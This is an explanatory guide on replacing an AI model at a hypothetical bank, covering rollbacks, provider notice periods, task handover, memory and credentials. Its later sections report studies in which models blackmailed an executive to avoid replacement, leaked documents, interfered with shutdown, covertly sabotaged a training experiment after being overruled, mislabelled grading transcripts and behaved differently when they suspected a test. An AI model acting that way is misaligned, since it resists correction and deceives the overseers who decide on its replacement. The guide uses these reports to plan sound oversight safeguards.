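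A team that has never practised a rollback doesn't know how long it takes. OpenAI needed about a day to return users to the previous GPT-4o in April 2025. At the 5% stage, when few customers would notice, the bank can practise by sending everyone back to the old model, timing it, and running part of its test suite before resuming the rollout.

### Notice periods and the time a validation takes

The provider's notice period limits how long the bank can keep the incumbent in reserve. For the invented bank, a full replacement might take 13 weeks:

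| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Record both versions and freeze the test suite | 1 |
| Compare the models item by item and re-tune the prompt | 2 |
| Search for unexpected changes, including a trial by staff | 2 |
| Recheck monitors and graders, and train reviewers | 1 |
| Shadow run | 1 |
| Staged rollout | 2 |
| Full service with the incumbent in reserve | 4 |

These are guesses for an organisation with serious risks and an existing test suite. GitLab plans one to two weeks for a simple update, such as moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, and one to two months for a complex one, such as adding a new provider.

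The three large providers differ a good deal in the notice they promise. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement, and warns that it may withdraw previews after about two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google's *Gemini deprecations*, last updated in June 2026, promises "advance notice" of the exact date but gives no minimum. Recent cases are a better guide than the promises:

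| Provider | Model | Announced | End of service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and two GPT-4o snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |
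| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | Requests redirected from 8 October 2026 | None in the release notes |

OpenAI does not explain in its list why GPT-4.1 and the GPT-4o snapshots got three months' notice instead of six. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement it announced in 2026.

With six months' notice, the bank could finish about three months before the shutdown, and with three months' notice it would finish almost exactly when the shutdown happens. With 60 days' notice, the provider would shut down the old model during the staged rollout, while most customers were still using it. GitLab aims to finish two to four weeks before the provider's cutoff, so 60 days' notice would leave it 32 to 46 days, which may be too few for one of its complex migrations.

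The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who had started testing in June could reasonably have kept to the original choice, though they would then have had to replace it sooner. OpenAI was also closing its evaluation platform. Existing tests became read-only on 31 October, and the platform was due to close on 30 November, 11 days before GPT-5 was due to shut down.

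The bank also has to check the retirement dates for the platform it uses. On its own cloud, Microsoft retires a generally available model 18 months after launch and limits it to existing customers after 12 months. Google blocks new access on its cloud platform one month before a model retires, so a team that hadn't already set up the old model there couldn't fall back on it in that last month. A customer who asked about the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* on Google's developer forum had found no shutdown date on one Google platform and 20 October 2026 on another.

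The bank can't rely on the notice alone, so it should start work when a plausible successor appears. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing an earliest retirement date for its active models. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, the date is 22 September 2027. To complete all 13 weeks with a month's margin, the bank would begin in late May 2027, about two months before the shortest permitted notice would arrive. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date, and the bank should ask about this before it needs it. The bank can also keep a model from another provider tested and ready. This requires a second round of evaluation but gives the bank a fallback if the candidate fails after the incumbent has been retired.

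## Replacing a model that works as an agent

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, such as a file system, an email account or a payment service. So far the bank's assistant has only answered messages and recorded complaints. Suppose the bank now lets it investigate complaints over several days, keep notes on each case, and pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. A replacement model would then take over the incumbent's unfinished investigations, its notes, its access to the bank's systems, and a spending limit that the bank granted because of the incumbent's record.

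### Finishing, restarting or handing over

The simplest course is to give the incumbent no new cases and let it finish the old ones. If it has 600 open cases and half of those still open close every three days, about 24 will be left after two weeks. The bank then has to choose whether the new model starts those cases again or takes them over partway through. It faces the same choice for all 600 if the provider shuts the incumbent down early.

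Experiments on changing models mid-task are few and recent. The largest, *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026), used 500 real software bugs. A cheap model began each repair, and a stronger model from the same developer took over partway through. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What the stronger model received | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
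|---|---|---|---|---|
| No handover (cheap model finished alone) | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Edited files and the full record of the work | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Edited files and the cheap model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| The original task, started again | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

When the stronger model took over from the cheaper, weaker one, restarting solved the most tasks in both pairs. In the Claude pair, it also cost less than continuing from the full record, even counting the discarded work. When the weaker model took over instead, removing the record lowered the success rate from 65.6% to 60.9% for Claude and from 81.0% to 75.4% for GPT. A replacement usually resembles the first case, in which a better model receives a weaker one's reasoning.

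The restart figures come from combining separate runs, and each task ran only once per set-up. Software work is also unusually easy to restart because the files can be restored to their original state. The bank can't take back an email or a refund, so a successor that restarts a case needs a list of everything the incumbent has already done.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, reached a seemingly opposite result. They interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 repairs and compared successors that got only the files with those that also got a log or notes. The full log cut the median number of actions and tool responses by 57% to 59%, and notes cut it by 20% to 46%. Success rates also rose, but for two of the three successors the gains from notes could have been due to chance.

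Two differences may explain the conflict. These successors were about as large as the model they replaced, so its reasoning was less likely to hold them back. Their instructions also presented the record as evidence to check, whereas Ganz and colleagues passed on the full record without announcing any change of model. The bank can easily copy that instruction. It should also tell the successor to check whether a case is already finished, since at 61 of the 181 points the fault had been repaired and the successor only had to avoid reintroducing it.

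In complaints, unlike software repairs, customers often reveal what they want bit by bit. Ganz and colleagues found that on tasks of that kind, a stronger Claude model taking over with the full record recovered 86% of its quality advantage, compared with 47% on the repairs.

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) at the bank NatWest studied the effects of changing models mid-conversation. Nine models each wrote the last reply in conversations that the other eight had begun. On a test of following accumulated instructions, success rates differed by −8 to +13 percentage points from those in conversations the last model had written alone. The difference was statistically significant in 18 of 72 pairings, where chance would produce about four. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, which resembles an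 ordinary upgrade, changed the rate by only one point. The study tested only one reply after each switch, so it can't show whether the effect fades or grows.

A successor can also keep departing from instructions as its predecessor did. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift* with a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit, but messages during the task pressed it to favour low-emission companies. Newer models resisted this pressure when they worked alone. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had started favouring those companies, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the profit goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

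In a longer variant, most successors recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares their predecessor had bought. A successor at the bank might likewise handle new complaints correctly but leave the incumbent's mistaken promises in place. The tests used 2025 models, and the effect varied a good deal when the researchers moved to a simulated emergency room. Still, the bank should have someone review the incumbent's open commitments before the successor takes them over.

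### Notes and memory

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, write memories of 48 invented histories. Each model then answered questions using its own memories and the other's. When the memories were free-form notes, Llama's accuracy rose from 37.6% with its own notes to 47.5% with Qwen's, and Qwen's fell from 47.2% with its own notes to 33.9% with Llama's. When the memories were records with fixed fields, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", using the other model's records changed accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

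Most of the loss with notes came from facts the note-writing model had left out. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%. A better model that takes over a weaker model's notes will therefore lack the same facts, and rewriting the notes in the new model's style recovered nothing. Goyal and Ray designed the fixed fields around the kinds of event in the histories, so records in real use would probably do less well. The two models also came from different developers, and nobody knows how far the figures apply to successive versions of one large model.

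If the bank keeps the original conversations, it may be able to repair the memory. When Qwen rebuilt its notes from the full history, it regained at least 90% of its normal performance in 34 of 48 cases. Llama never did, because it ran out of output space. Neither model reached that level by rewriting the old notes without the history.

The search system also needs checking. Agents often find old notes through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Moving the whole store to a newer embedding model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but moving half of it raised accuracy by only 5.0. The partial move produced no error because the old and new lists had the same length.

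Notes also omit what their writer does by habit. According to *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), notes written by GPT-6 Astra helped other models with robot-control tasks. But Astra always closed the gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so its notes never mentioned this, and the other models didn't learn to do it.

The successor should rely on its predecessor's notes about as much as a new employee relies on a former colleague's. Checking every line would waste the predecessor's work, so the bank can require a check only where an error would be hard to undo. For example, if a note states that a customer has proved her identity, the successor should confirm this in the bank's own records before it pays her. No note should widen the successor's permissions. A fraudster may have tricked the predecessor into recording an instruction, and a successor that obeyed old notes would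 keep following it.

### Credentials and permissions

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent into other systems. Each model needs its own key. If both use the same one during the overlap, the bank can't tell from the payment log which model made a refund, and it can't cut off one without cutting off the other. The bank should also list any jobs the old model has scheduled, since these may keep running under its key after the model has stopped.

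Permissions are harder to transfer. No experiment seems to have compared ways of transferring them, so the case for making a successor earn them again rests on reasoning. The incumbent may be allowed to issue $200 refunds because people checked its earlier refunds and found them correct, but those checks are evidence only about the incumbent. A successor can be better at the work and still overstep more often, as one evaluator found with GPT-6 Astra.

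Suppose people have checked n refunds by one model and found no errors. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is then below about 3 / n. If L is the most it may pay without approval, the average loss per refund is at most:

(3 / n) × L

For the incumbent, with 5,000 checked refunds and a $200 limit, this comes to 12 cents. To keep the successor's figure at 12 cents, the bank would raise its limit in steps:

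| Refunds checked without an error | Limit without approval |
|---|---|
| 300 | $12 |
| 1,500 | $60 |
| 5,000 | $200 |

At 250 refunds a day and two minutes per check, regaining the full limit takes 20 days and a little over eight hours of staff time each day. The bank could shorten this period by having the candidate model decide past refund cases in a test environment. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking, and tests of deliberate misbehaviour give reason to doubt this.

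### When the outgoing model learns of its replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model independently and intentionally chooses a harmful action. Anthropic gave 16 models the role of "Alex", an agent that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval, and did not tell them to do anything harmful. Each model read emails revealing that the executive who planned to replace it that day was having an affair.

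The researchers varied two conditions separately. One was the threat of replacement. The other was a conflict of goals, in which the model's instructions told it to serve American interests while the company was turning to a global strategy. To study the conflict without the threat, they used another scenario, in which emails guaranteed that the model would stay in service and a supposed rival company asked it for confidential documents. Each rate comes from 100 runs:

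| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaked documents: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
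| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The middle column shows the case closest to an ordinary upgrade, because the emails described a successor with the same goals and better performance. Six of the 16 models blackmailed in at most 1% of those runs, but five did so in more than 60%. In the control condition, with neither threat nor conflict, no model blackmailed, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

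Critics can fairly call the scenario contrived. The researchers had rewritten it repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave, removed the harmless alternatives, and placed the affair and the shutdown side by side, which may have suggested the blackmail. Anthropic concedes all of this. It replies that the aim was early warning, that models from other developers behaved similarly although nobody had tuned the scenario to them, and that it knew of no such case in real use. The percentages therefore measure behavior in one unusual scenario, not the chance that a deployed agent will resist an upgrade.

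The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation. Anthropic infers that artificial tests may understate the problem, but the researchers didn't control which runs the model called real, so something else about those runs could explain the gap. Asking the question also had a large effect. The model called 21.4% of the runs real and 64.8% an evaluation, so its overall blackmail rate was below 30% even if it blackmailed in every run where it reached no verdict.

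### What later models do

The 2025 rates are out of date, at least for Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation. The technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. The models seem to have treated the email scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do.

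Training the model on scenarios similar to the tests, using examples in which it declined to misbehave, reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas, did equally well and improved behaviour more widely. The researchers warn that training directly on the test scenario can lower the score without making the model much safer elsewhere.

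The earliest perfect scores are weak evidence because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than later models. Anthropic withheld the full results for a group of similar scenarios from Haiku 4.5's system card, which Willison quotes, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Later models had no such training, so their scores are stronger evidence, but their training data may have included descriptions of the well-known scenario.

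Independent work found other forms of resistance. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight sometimes acted against their instructions to protect themselves or another model, for example by interfering with a shutdown or introducing errors into their work. The results for these two Claude models show that a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't rule out other kinds of resistance. The researchers told Fortune that the models may be copying human patterns of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, but neither explanation is established.

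### Models that help to build or assess their successors

Anthropic's account of its training also shows how much one model can affect the next. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to draft and rewrite the advice conversations they used for training. They chose it over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment. The final rewriting step mattered most, since leaving it out raised the trained model's misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%.

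*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model worked as an agent at an AI company. The agent had objected to a training experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself, and managers had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid the change and let the team believe the training had worked. The other 11 models interfered openly in 80 of 220 runs and secretly in one more.

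The study doesn't rank the models reliably. Researchers, some of them at Anthropic, developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 12 of its 20 runs Gemini mentioned that the scenario might be a test. A model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still do so about 14% of the time. In another scenario, models mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. A developer that uses one model to grade the next needs that model to label transcripts honestly.

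A grader that doesn't favour its own model family can still share the faults of the model it checks, and so may miss the same fault in every model. Kutasov and colleagues found that selecting training examples with a preference model, an automatic scorer of replies, worked worse than selecting them with a language model given explicit instructions. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of proper behaviour in the situations those examples covered.

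The value of a second check depends on how often it misses what the first one missed:

chance that both miss = (chance that the first misses) × (chance that the second misses, given that the first did)

Suppose the first grader misses 10% of bad transcripts. If a second grader from the same model family misses 70% of those, 7% of bad transcripts go undetected, compared with 2% if the second grader comes from another family and misses 20%. These figures are invented, but the bank can estimate its own by mixing 50 transcripts with known faults into those being graded and counting how many each grader catches. Different families can still share training data and blind spots, and every model tested in the peer-preservation research showed protective behaviour. People should therefore read a random sample of transcripts, including some that both graders passed.

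### Precautions and what they cost

Real cases of agents resisting replacement seem to be rare or absent, though agents have retaliated over lesser matters. Lynch and colleagues cite an incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The precautions below mostly take little effort, and they also protect against ordinary mistakes.

During the overlap, the bank should limit the incumbent's access to what its remaining cases require. Anthropic recommends human approval for actions with irreversible consequences, and care over what information an agent can see. An agent that handles refunds doesn't need to read the managers' email, including their plans to replace it. Narrower access will sometimes stall a legitimate case, and a reviewer will have to spend a few minutes on each one.

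The bank should keep the incumbent's logs, notes and original case histories somewhere that neither model can edit. It will need these records when it repairs the successor's memory or investigates a payment that someone disputes months later. They contain customers' private details, so Goyal and Ray advise encrypting them, limiting access and deleting them on a schedule.

Revoking the incumbent's credentials at a fixed time conflicts with keeping it ready for a rollback. The bank can disable the credentials when the successor takes all the traffic, and let the duty manager issue new, short-lived ones if the incumbent has to return. This adds some minutes to a rollback, which the bank can measure in the rehearsal at the 5% stage. After the four weeks in reserve, the bank deletes the incumbent's access, and any forgotten job that still depends on it will fail. Discovering such a job then,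 while staff are watching for failures, is better than leaving an unsupervised credential in use.

Neither model should be able to approve, delay or cancel the replacement. The incumbent can supply logs and the candidate can supply test answers, but a named person should decide, using at least some evidence that neither model produced or graded. This is slower than letting an automated pipeline promote whichever model scores higher. For a bank that changes models about once a year, it would take perhaps a few days of senior staff time.
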